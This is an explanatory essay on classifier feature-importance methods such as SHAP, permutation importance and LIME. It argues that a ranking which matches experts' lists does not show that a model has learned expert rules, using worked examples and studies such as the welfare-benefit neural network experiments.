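# Do feature-importance rankings show that a classifier has learned expert knowledge?

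## Importance scores and the argument built on them

A feature-importance ranking orders the inputs of a machine-learning model by how much each one matters to the model's predictions. Researchers in medicine, network security and other fields publish these rankings alongside the accuracy of their models, and many compare the top-ranked inputs with what specialists look at. When the two are similar, researchers often conclude that the model has learned what the specialists know. How far the similarity supports that conclusion depends first on what the ranking measures, and researchers use "importance" for quite different calculations.

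### Classifiers, features and targets

A classifier is a model that assigns cases to classes, such as a patient to "heart failure" or "no heart failure", or a network connection to "attack" or "normal traffic". Its developers collect training data, which are past cases whose class they already know, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those classes as closely as possible. Each input variable is called a feature, and the real outcome or label is called the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network for critical care, where age and pre-existing conditions are features and the patient's death or survival is the target.

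The target is distinct from the prediction. For example, the network may predict a 0.80 risk of death for a patient who lives. Some importance scores are based on the predictions alone, while others are based on how well the predictions match the target.

A flexible model can also fit chance patterns in its training data that will never recur. Developers therefore hold back some cases as test data and measure accuracy on them. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) recommend also using test data to compute any importance score that measures prediction error, because features that are random noise can look important on the training data.

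A reader can see directly how a very small model uses each feature, but most classifiers in current use are too large for that. A random forest, for instance, averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees (Scornet, 2020, *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*), too many for anyone to follow. Importance scores summarise the model's behaviour as one number per feature. A local score describes a single prediction, so age may matter a great deal for one patient and hardly at all for the next. A global score covers the whole dataset, and sorting the features by it produces the ranking.

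### Decrease in impurity

The oldest of the common scores comes from decision trees. A tree puts each case through a series of tests on single features ("is systolic blood pressure above 140?") until the case reaches an end point that holds a prediction. At each branching point, or node, the algorithm that grows the tree looks for the test that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes are, among the training cases that reach it. One common measure, the Gini impurity, equals 2*p*(1 − *p*) for two classes, where *p* is the share of cases in one of them. It is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a group with only one class.

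*From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) defines the decrease at a node as the node's impurity minus the weighted average impurity of its left and right branches:

$$\Delta i = i_{\text{node}} - \left(q_L\, i_L + q_R\, i_R\right)$$

where *i* is the impurity and *q* the share of the node's cases that goes left or right. Take 100 patients, 50 of them ill, so that the impurity is 0.5. A test on blood pressure sends 60 patients to the left, 15 of them ill, and 40 to the right, 35 of them ill. The impurities of the two groups are 0.375 and about 0.219, their weighted average is about 0.31, and the test has lowered the impurity by about 0.19. To score a feature, the software adds up these decreases over all nodes that test the feature, weights each by the share of cases that reached the node, and averages the total over the trees of the forest. A decrease of 0.10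 at a node that only 60 of the 100 patients reach counts as 0.06.

The result is called "mean decrease in impurity" or "gain". It is a by-product of training that measures how much the feature helped to sort the training cases by class as the trees grew. Scornet proved that in regression problems, where the target is a number, the score has a clear meaning if the features are independent and do not interact, because the scores then split the variance of the output into one share per feature. Scornet calls importance "intrinsically ill-defined" for features that depend on one another or interact.

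### Permutation importance

The second score for random forests works on any other kind of model as well. The analyst measures the error of the finished classifier on the test data, shuffles the values of one feature among the cases, and measures the error again. Each patient now has somebody else's blood pressure and keeps their own age, weight and diagnosis. Ewald and colleagues define the score as the difference between the two errors:

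$$PI_j = e_{\text{shuffled}} - e_{\text{original}}$$

where *e* is the classifier's average error in predicting the target, first with the values of feature *j* shuffled and then with the original values. If a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 test patients right, and 780 after the shuffling of blood pressure, the permutation importance of blood pressure is 0.07. The analyst usually repeats the shuffling several times and takes the average. In the original version for random forests, which *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) traces to the statistician Leo Breiman, each tree's error comes from the training cases that the tree had not seen.

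Shuffling doesn't change the classifier, so the score measures how much accuracy this particular model loses when one feature's values no longer belong to the right cases. Shuffling breaks the feature's link to the target and also its link to the other features. A conditional variant keeps the link to the other features, for example by replacing a patient's blood pressure with a value that fits the patient's age and weight. Another variant, leave-one-covariate-out, trains a new model without the feature and compares the errors of the two models.

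These are separate questions, and Ewald and colleagues illustrate them with a doctor who has several biomarkers (measurable signs in the blood, for example) and a disease to predict. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers have any association with the disease, whether a biomarker is still worth measuring once all the others are available, or whether some chosen group of the others could replace it. They stress that no single score can answer more than one of these questions. In their example, which uses a public dataset of daily bicycle rentals with 731 days and 12 features, a random forest accounted for 90 per cent of the variance on test data. Permutation and leave-one-covariate-out ranked its features differently, even those near the top of both lists, such as temperature and season.

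### SHAP

SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), the dominant score in recent studies, explains single predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The features are the team, and the earnings are the difference between the classifier's output for one case and its average output.

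Suppose a classifier estimates a patient's risk of heart disease from two features, blood pressure and age. With neither feature known, the expected output is 0.20. With blood pressure alone it is 0.50, with age alone 0.30, and with both 0.80. The rise to explain is 0.60. How much of it belongs to blood pressure depends on the order in which the features come in. If blood pressure comes first, it lifts the output from 0.20 to 0.50, a contribution of 0.30, and age adds another 0.30. If age comes first, it contributes only 0.10, and blood pressure then lifts the output from 0.30 to 0.80, a contribution of 0.50. SHAP averages over the two orders:

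| Order | Contribution of blood pressure | Contribution of age |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, then age | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Age, then blood pressure | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The scores 0.40 and 0.20 sum to 0.60, exactly the distance from the average output to this patient's output.

For any number of features *M*, the Shapley formula performs the same averaging:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} w(S)\,\bigl[v(S + i) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad w(S) = \frac{s!\,(M-s-1)!}{M!}$$

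*S* runs through every subset of features that excludes feature *i*, *s* is the number of features in *S*, and *v(S)* is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in expected output when feature *i* becomes known as well. The weight *w(S)* is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, both weights are one half, so the formula gives ½(0.50 − 0.20) + ½(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.40 for blood pressure.

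Blood pressure alone raises the output by 0.30 and age alone by 0.10. The remaining 0.20 of the rise appears only when the two are combined, and SHAP gives each feature half of it. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) tested whether people find such a division natural. They showed 34 participants a small tree in which a cough and a fever together raise a disease risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the SHAP values in that case.

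The mathematical case for SHAP rests on a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee require that the scores add up to the model's output, that a missing feature receives zero, and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, only the Shapley formula meets all three requirements.

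The formula uses the classifier's output when some features are unknown, but a classifier normally needs a value for every feature. The software therefore fills in many values for the unknown features and averages the outputs. It either chooses values that are likely given the known features or, more simply, takes them from other cases as if the features were independent. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026), a study of which tumour fragments provoke an immune response, used 50 such background cases for a model with seven features. The number of feature subsets also doubles with every added feature. Seven features have 128 subsets, but several hundred have too many for any computer to go through. Most programs therefore estimate the formula's average over subsets from a sample of them. For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues found a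 faster way to calculate the exact values, which explains one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Analysts can therefore compute SHAP values for every case in a dataset.

### LIME and gradient maps

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had proposed a different way to explain a single prediction. Their method, LIME, approximates the classifier near one case with a model simple enough to read. It first describes the case in terms a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches an image contains. It then removes some of these parts at random to create many altered versions, and runs the classifier on each. Finally, it fits a linear model with a limited number of terms to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance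 scores, which indicate which parts of the case push the prediction up or down when the case changes a little. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts flu, and the scores for "sneeze" and "headache" count in favour of that prediction while the score for "no fatigue" counts against it.

For image classifiers, whose features are pixels, researchers often measure importance with the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how fast a class's score changes as each pixel changes, which takes a single backward pass through the network. The values can be plotted as a map whose bright areas mark the pixels where a tiny change would alter the score most. The same pixel position may show skin in one photograph and background in the next, so ranking pixels over a whole dataset would mean little, and comparisons with experts usually concern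 regions of individual images.

### From single cases to a ranking

A SHAP value belongs to one feature in one case, and it can be negative. To rank features, analysts usually drop the signs and average over the cases. Suppose blood pressure has SHAP values of 0.40, −0.30 and 0.05 in three patients, and age has 0.20 in each. The mean absolute values are 0.25 and 0.20, so blood pressure ranks first. If the signs were kept, the positive and negative values for blood pressure would largely cancel, leaving a mean of 0.05, and age would rank first.

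Averaging also hides whether a feature matters moderately for everyone or greatly for a few. Lundberg and colleagues trained a mortality model on 9,932 participants in an American health survey. Age was the most important feature overall, while systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority in whom it was high. They therefore plot the individual values beside the ranking. To give an overall view without averaging, Ribeiro and colleagues selected a small set of representative cases and showed the LIME explanation for each.

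| Score | Scope | Question it answers | Does the target enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease in impurity | Whole dataset | How much did the feature help to separate the classes as the trees grew? | Yes, in the training data |
| Permutation importance | Whole dataset | How much accuracy does the finished model lose when the feature's values no longer match the cases? | Yes, preferably in test data |
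| SHAP | One case; averaged for a ranking | How far did the feature move this prediction from the average prediction? | No |
| LIME | One case | Which parts of the case push the prediction up or down nearby? | No |
| Gradient map | One image | Which pixels would alter the class score most if they changed slightly? | No |

The last column is relevant to what a ranking can describe. Ewald and colleagues note that a ranking by average SHAP values depends only on the classifier's predictions, not on the true outcomes. SHAP values therefore describe a classifier's wrong predictions as fully as its right ones.

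### The argument from a match with experts

The idea of checking a classifier against expert knowledge dates back to LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that a doctor who sees the symptoms behind a flu prediction can compare them with prior knowledge and decide whether to trust the prediction. Haufe and colleagues describe the same expectation in cancer screening, where a radiologist would probably trust a diagnosis if told that it was based on the same patch of tissue the radiologist finds suspicious. With SHAP, the check has moved from single predictions to whole models. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of prediction models in cardiac surgery, describes SHAP as routine in that field.

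Zhou, Luo and Du (2026) make the full argument in *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*. They trained classifiers to recognise this condition, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, using 11,692 electrocardiograms, of which 2,258 were labelled positive. Cardiologists had assigned the labels from the electrocardiograms themselves, and three existing programs supplied between 529 and 782 measurements per recording. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.986, meaning that it gave a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one 98.6 per cent of the time. Its top three features by mean absolute SHAP value were the duration of the T wave in lead V6 (0.438), a shift of the ST segment in the same lead (0.322) and age (0.289). Cardiologists know changes of the T wave and ST segment in leads V5 and V6 as the "strain pattern"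 of this condition. Zhou and colleagues write that the SHAP results "validate our models' decision-making processes".

Volpi e Silva, Nogueira-Pileggi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, make a similar argument about a classifier that predicts heart failure from Brazilian public health records. They chose the candidate features with help from cardiologists and the national guideline. Specialists also helped design a flowchart for spotting probable cases that no doctor had coded as heart failure. Some high-ranking features, including echocardiography and acute myocardial infarction, also appear in the flowchart. The authors think this overlap makes it more credible that the model captures clinical patterns "rather than artefacts of coding or noise".

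Other authors make the comparison more explicit or draw a weaker conclusion from it. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026) reports an expert review of the 20 features with the highest positive scores in a classifier of APDS, a rare immune disorder. Eighteen were consistent with known signs of the disease, and the exceptions were tetanus and rhonchi, a rattling sound in the breath. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) claims only "face validity" for a model whose top-ranked features are age, body mass index and physical activity. Outside medicine, *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that security analysts can use SHAP rankings to verify that a model agrees with what they know about network attacks.

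In these studies, the argument from the match to the conclusion takes a sentence or two, but the strong version needs six premises besides the match.

1. The score reports what the classifier relies on. A separate procedure produced the ranking, and the ranking has to be faithful, that is, it has to reflect what the classifier actually computes. Otherwise the experts agree with the explanation method and not necessarily with the classifier.

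2. A high-ranking feature is informative about the target. Doctors name a sign because its presence tells them something about the disease. The match indicates shared knowledge only if the feature carries that information in the classifier's data as well.

3. The ranking is not an accident of one training run. Chance enters training in several places, such as the selection of cases for each tree or the starting values of a neural network. A second run would have to put much the same features at the top.

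4. The match with the expert list is closer than the data would give without any learned expertise. If a dataset has 20 features and experts endorse 15 of them, a top ten drawn by lot will contain seven or eight endorsed features on average. A simple count of which features correlate with the target may do better still.

5. The match does not come from expert judgement already recorded in the data. Medical records contain the diagnoses that doctors made and the tests that they ordered on suspicion. A classifier can pick up the traces of these decisions without the knowledge that led to them.

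6. The ranking would have exposed a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Explanations do sometimes expose one. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data, and LIME scores revealed that it leaned on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. In *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework*, a study of children's respiratory diseases, an unusually high SHAP score led the authors to a text field that already contained diagnostic findings such as "wheeze present", and they removed it. To take a ranking without such oddities as reassurance is to assume that a shortcut would have shown up in the same way.

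The conclusion is that the classifier has learned what the experts know. This could mean anything from using the same variables as the experts to drawing the same inferences from those variables.

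## What it would mean for a classifier to have learned expert knowledge

Consider a simplified rule from cancer care. Chemotherapy can leave a patient with very few neutrophils, the white blood cells that attack bacteria, and an infection can then become dangerous within hours. Doctors therefore give antibiotics at once if the patient has a temperature of 38 °C or more and a neutrophil count below 0.5 billion per litre of blood. To say that a classifier has learned this rule may mean any of the following, roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest:

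1. The classifier uses the features that doctors use, here temperature and neutrophil count.
2. It uses them in the right direction and at the right thresholds. A higher temperature and a lower count favour antibiotics, and the answer changes at 38 °C and 0.5.
3. It combines them by the doctors' rule. Both signs must be present, and neither is enough alone.
4. It represents the doctors' concept internally. Doctors call the combination "neutropenic fever" and treat it as one condition, so something inside the classifier would have to stand for that condition.
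5. It keeps to the rule in patients unlike those in its training data.

### Two classifiers with the same ranking

Suppose that, of 1,000 chemotherapy patients, 100 have a fever and 200 have a low neutrophil count. The two are unrelated, so 20 patients have both and need antibiotics. Classifier A flags exactly these 20. Classifier B flags anyone with a temperature below 36 °C (50 patients) or a neutrophil count above 10 (20 patients, one of whom also has a low temperature).

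The mean absolute SHAP values for classifier A are 0.036 for temperature and 0.032 for neutrophil count. For classifier B they are 0.093 and 0.037. All other features score zero in both, so both classifiers rank temperature first and neutrophil count second, which a doctor would approve of.

| Claim | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses temperature and neutrophil count | Yes | Yes |
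| Direction and thresholds | Alarm for 38 °C or more and a count below 0.5 | Alarm for less than 36 °C or a count above 10 |
| Combination | Both signs required | Either sign is enough |
| Internal concept | Suppose one internal unit is active only when both of the doctors' signs are present, and it sets off the alarm | No such unit |
| A new ward where 400 of 1,000 patients have both of the doctors' signs | Detects all 400 | Detects none |

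The ranking omits the direction of each feature's effect because the analyst drops the signs before averaging. It also omits the thresholds, because each feature gets one number for its whole range of values, and the rule for combining features, because each feature is scored separately. Plots of the individual SHAP values would show that low temperatures set off B's alarm.

B is right about 911 of the 1,000 patients because only 20 need antibiotics, but it misses all 20. Anyone who counted the missed cases would reject it. A classifier can also break the experts' rule in ways that barely show up in ordinary test data.

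### Networks trained on a known rule

Medical records rarely come with the exact rule that produced their labels, so nobody can check how much of it a classifier has learned. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, avoided this problem by generating artificial cases from a rule. They took the rule from a 1993 study by the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, who had invented a welfare benefit for pensioners visiting their spouse in hospital. An applicant is eligible if all six of these conditions hold:

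- The applicant is of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men).
- The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
- The applicant is the patient's spouse.
- The applicant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
- The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
- The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

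Twelve features determine eligibility, and the researchers added 52 noise features. They trained small neural networks on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible, and the networks classified about 99 per cent of new cases correctly. The researchers then built test sets in which five of the six conditions always hold, so that the remaining one decides eligibility. The networks scored about 52 per cent on the set for age and gender and about 50 per cent on the set for patient type and distance. These scores are no better than chance, so the networks had not learned either condition.

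The high accuracy was possible because an ineligible applicant in the training data failed 4.1 conditions on average. A network that has learned only four of the six conditions can therefore still reject nearly every ineligible applicant. Bench-Capon had calculated that four conditions suffice for 98.95 per cent of cases. Steging and colleagues also trained networks on data in which every ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition, so that each condition matters by itself. The table gives the average accuracy over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer.

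| Training data | Ordinary test cases | Test cases that fail at most one condition | Age and gender only | Patient type and distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 cases that fail at most one condition | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases that fail at most one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

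Adding more ordinary data helped only a little with the two missing conditions, but choosing better cases helped a great deal. Networks could also respond to age in the right direction but at the wrong threshold. In Bench-Capon's original experiment, networks trained on the harder cases began to accept women at 45 and men at 50, instead of at 60 and 65. In the newer study, networks used the correct ages once they had 50,000 of the harder cases.

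The researchers found a similar gap with an actual law, the Dutch rules on when someone must repair damage they have caused. Networks trained on about a third of the possible cases reached 98 to 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary test cases. The law also requires that the act can be imputed to the person. In cases that failed only this condition, the networks should have output 0, but they output 0.875 on average.

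In a companion study, *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij computed SHAP values for the welfare networks. For the networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, the ranking revealed a fault: gender and patient type were missing from the top 20 features, and distance scored no higher than the noise. For the networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, the ranking looked right. All the relevant features scored high except gender, which decides only the few cases between the ages of 60 and 65. Yet these networks scored only 64 per cent on the test of patient type and distance. They used both features but did not follow the rule. LIME explanations of individual cases agreed with the SHAP results. Steging and colleagues conclude that a system can "know what is important without knowing why".

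The condition on distance shows what a ranking leaves out. Suppose a network has to learn only this condition, half the patients are in-patients, and half the applicants live near the hospital. Knowing only the distance or only the patient type leaves the chance of eligibility at 0.5. If the patient is an in-patient and the applicant lives near, the two facts together raise it to 1, and SHAP assigns 0.25 to each feature. If the patient is an out-patient and the applicant lives near, they lower it to 0, and each feature gets −0.25. Both absolute values are 0.25 in every case. A network that had learned the opposite condition, and so approved only ineligible applicants, would have the same two scores.

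### Concepts and unfamiliar cases

A classifier may apply a rule correctly and still contain nothing that corresponds to the experts' concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews what researchers require to say that an internal feature, a pattern of activity inside a model, represents something. The pattern must be sensitive, appearing whenever the thing is present in the input, in whatever form, and specific, so that it is strongest only for that thing. On some theories of concepts, it must also play a causal role in the model's behaviour.

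Their main example is a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older language model. The pattern responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers amplified it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. By the same standard, a unit for neutropenic fever would have to respond only to both signs together, and changing its activity would have to change the alarm. Input rankings contain no information about such units. Findings about a model's interior also need interpretation, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a general logic for inferring mechanisms from them.

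Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, distinguishes between a researcher being able to read information out of a model's activity and the model itself using that information. People often conflate the two when they talk about "learning a concept". Wu then shows that even full use of a concept does not guarantee that a system could form a new one. In Wu's example, two systems have the same accurate map of six places and answer every possible question about routes correctly. Both then receive reports about a different set of connections. One draws a new map from the reports, and the other keeps the old one. No question about the original map could have told the two systems apart. Similarly, a classifier's perfect use of a medical rule does not show that it could work out a new rule from new cases, which is part of what people expect of a medical expert.

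The claim about unfamiliar cases also needs its own evidence. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a model may predict well because it has found a causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accidental regularity in its training data. All three may be indistinguishable on test data of the same kind as the training data. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that, for models with very many inputs, many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships in the observed data. Accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are therefore not enough to show that a model has found the right mechanism.

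### Faithful and plausible explanations

The argument so far has assumed that the ranking is faithful to the classifier, meaning that it accurately reflects how the classifier makes decisions. Experts do not test this assumption when they compare the ranking with their own list. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people find convincing. An explanation can be one without the other. For example, a separate program trained on human-written explanations may produce very convincing reasons for a model's decisions without any access to how the model made them.

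Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility. People who need an explanation of how a model works can't tell whether it is correct, because they would have to know already how the model works. A list of "right" features prepared in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the list records what the model should do rather than what it does. They also warn against judging explanations by how much they help users. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, but the highlights would not show how it works.

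The confusion can do harm. In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reasonable-sounding explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Because every explanation simplifies, they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of cases, rather than require perfect faithfulness.

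Faithfulness and agreement with experts therefore need separate measurements. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) scores faithfulness without input from experts, by making small changes to a case and counting how often the simple model behind the explanation gives nearly the same output as the classifier. It uses "alignment" for the extent to which the highlighted features fit prior knowledge. Researchers who grade explanation methods by alignment may penalise the faithful ones. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes an image classifier that relies on texture or on noise in its training data. A faithful explanation of that classifier will look wrong to people and get a low score.

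Even a faithful list of inputs can mislead people about how the model uses them. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg studied text classifiers built in two parts. The first part selects some words and the second makes the prediction from those words alone, so the prediction is certainly based on the selected words. But the first part could also signal the answer through its choice of words, for instance by choosing words near the beginning for one class and near the end for the other, so the words' meaning may matter less than readers will assume. To see whether the selections carried such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On a task with two classes, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, it reached about 60 and 63 per cent for two of the systems. They say this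 doesn't prove that the systems used the signal, but nothing in the systems' design prevented it.

### When agreement is evidence about the classifier

Agreement with experts should still count in a classifier's favour, at least a little, if disagreement counts against it. If a classifier relied on irrelevant features, a faithful ranking of its features would usually look odd to experts. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model, such as a reliance on noise.

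How strongly a match with the expert list counts as evidence depends on how often a poor classifier, one that relies on medically irrelevant features, would also match. Suppose an analyst thinks a classifier is equally likely to rely on relevant or irrelevant features. If 80 per cent of classifiers that rely on relevant features would match the list, but only 20 per cent of poor ones would, a match raises the probability of relevance from 50 to 80 per cent. If experts chose nearly all the candidate features in advance, as cardiologists helped to do in the Brazilian heart failure study, even a poor classifier will rank mostly features that experts endorsed. If 70 per cent of poor classifiers would then match, a match raises the probability only to 53 per cent. It does not raise the probability at all if the explanation method produces plausible rankings whatever the classifier does.

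The welfare experiments meet these requirements fairly well. Only 12 of the 64 features were relevant, so a random top twelve would contain two or three of them on average. When SHAP ranked nearly all the relevant features above the noise, that was good evidence that the networks had found them, and Steging and colleagues call it a non-trivial result. But it wasn't evidence that the networks had learned the right rule, because a network that applied the wrong rule to the right features would have produced a similar ranking, and some of the networks did apply the wrong rule to the right features.

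### Predictive success and understanding

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts that Carl Hempel considered understanding a psychological by-product of science and irrelevant to the philosophy of science. Later philosophers, including Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, developed theories of understanding based on what scientists do. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish two questions in today's debate about machine learning, one about understanding *in* a model and the other about understanding *with* a model.

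They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they describe three levels of understanding in language models. A model may connect the many appearances of one thing, connect things into facts about the world, or replace many memorised facts with a compact principle that links them. They argue that these sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude shortcuts in the same model, so correct answers alone do not show which kind produced them.

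Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks the other question, which is what scientists can learn about the world with a model they cannot see through. Sullivan's answer is that opacity matters less than "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about. Three neural networks of similar opacity illustrate this:

- One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so the link is strong.
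- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and the link is weaker.
- A third guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, with a reported accuracy of 91 per cent for men. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose for profile pictures. Here the link is very weak.

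High accuracy did not establish, in any of the three cases, whether the classifier had learned expert knowledge. On this account, expert knowledge helps doctors learn from the melanoma network because it provides the evidence that a mole's appearance matters. That is a fact about moles and dermatology, and it would be true even if the network had nothing like a dermatologist's concepts.

Other philosophers have since questioned how much such models explain. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that these models are already well connected to data and that the real uncertainty is about the causal mechanisms behind the patterns they find. Jensen compares them to phenomenological models, which describe how measurements go together without explaining why. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, use the same comparison and conclude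 that building a machine-learning model mostly does not depend on the theory of the field where it is applied. If they are right, a developer can build an accurate classifier with very little medical theory, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it has learned that theory.

### Which evidence earns which credit

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes a closely related mistake. Researchers use large language models to predict people's choices and give reasons for them, and some then say that the model explains the decisions. Wang credits a model with prediction when it predicts accurately on new data, and with producing a rationale when experts find its reasons convincing. Crediting it with explanation requires evidence that its account tracks what actually caused the decision.

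Wang asks researchers who claim to have an explanation to say what it is about, rule out weaker systems that could have produced the same result, choose a test suited to the claim, and limit the claim to what they tested. Suppose a language model predicts how people choose between gambles and mentions their aversion to losses. A program that was told each choice could say the same thing afterwards. A better test would present the same gamble as a gain and then as a loss, and check whether people's choices change as the explanation implies.

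The same argument applies to classifiers. High test accuracy shows that a classifier predicts well, and experts' approval of its feature-importance ranking shows that the ranking gives a plausible account of how it does so. Before concluding that the classifier has learned the experts' rule, researchers need a test that a classifier with the same accuracy and ranking but a different rule would fail. The test sets that isolate one welfare condition provide such a test.

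Wang considers the objection that human experts also give selective reasons, often after the fact, and that psychologists have found that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their own judgements. Wang replies that this is why psychologists treat such reports as data to be checked. The same caution applies to the expert list in a comparison of rankings. The list records what specialists say they look at, which may differ from what they use when they decide, so a classifier could match the list without matching the specialists' decisions.

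## Whether an importance score shows what the classifier relies on

The argument that a classifier has learned expert knowledge because its top-ranked features match those experts use first assumes that the classifier relies on those features. In the most direct sense, a classifier relies on a feature if changing the feature would change its output. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would lower the predicted risk of default, and a radiologist may ask whether a classifier responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP values alone cannot, in general, answer such questions.

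### One score for a flat model and a steep one

The proof uses two properties of SHAP. One is the rule that the scores for a case add up to the distance between its output and the average output, which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here *φ<sub>j</sub>* is the score of feature *j*, *f(x)* is the output for the case *x*, and the last term is the average output over a set of baseline cases *X*, such as the training data. The other property is linearity. If a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model:

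$$f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_j(f) = \phi(f_j)$$

Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, also has both properties. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline case, such as an all-black image, to the case in question. It then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature between the two cases.

When a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the score. If the feature is 0 in the baseline case and 1 in the case to be explained, the score is the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0, regardless of its output at other values.

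| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Behaviour around 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Flat: the output reaches 1 at 0.5 and stays there | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | Steep: the output is 0 up to 0.9, then climbs by 1 for every 0.1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | Steep: the output is 0 up to 0.8, drops to −1 at 0.9, then climbs by 1 for every 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | Flat: the output is always 0 | 0 |

A small change in the feature would alter the output of B and C but not that of A and D. The scores don't show this difference, because A and B share one score and C and D share the other. They correctly measure how far the output has moved from the baseline, but not how the model responds to the feature near this case. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results.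 That inference can fail, since model C has a score of zero but responds strongly to the feature.

### The impossibility theorem

To cover models with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading the scores as a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the model's output is constant when feature *j* changes by up to *δ*, and the alternative that the output varies by at least *ε*. The reader sees only the scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the reader does worst.

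A reader who ignores the scores and rejects at random 30 per cent of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Any other rate of random rejection also gives a sum of 1. The theorem states that no way of reading the scores of a complete and linear method can do better:

$$\text{Specificity} \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}$$

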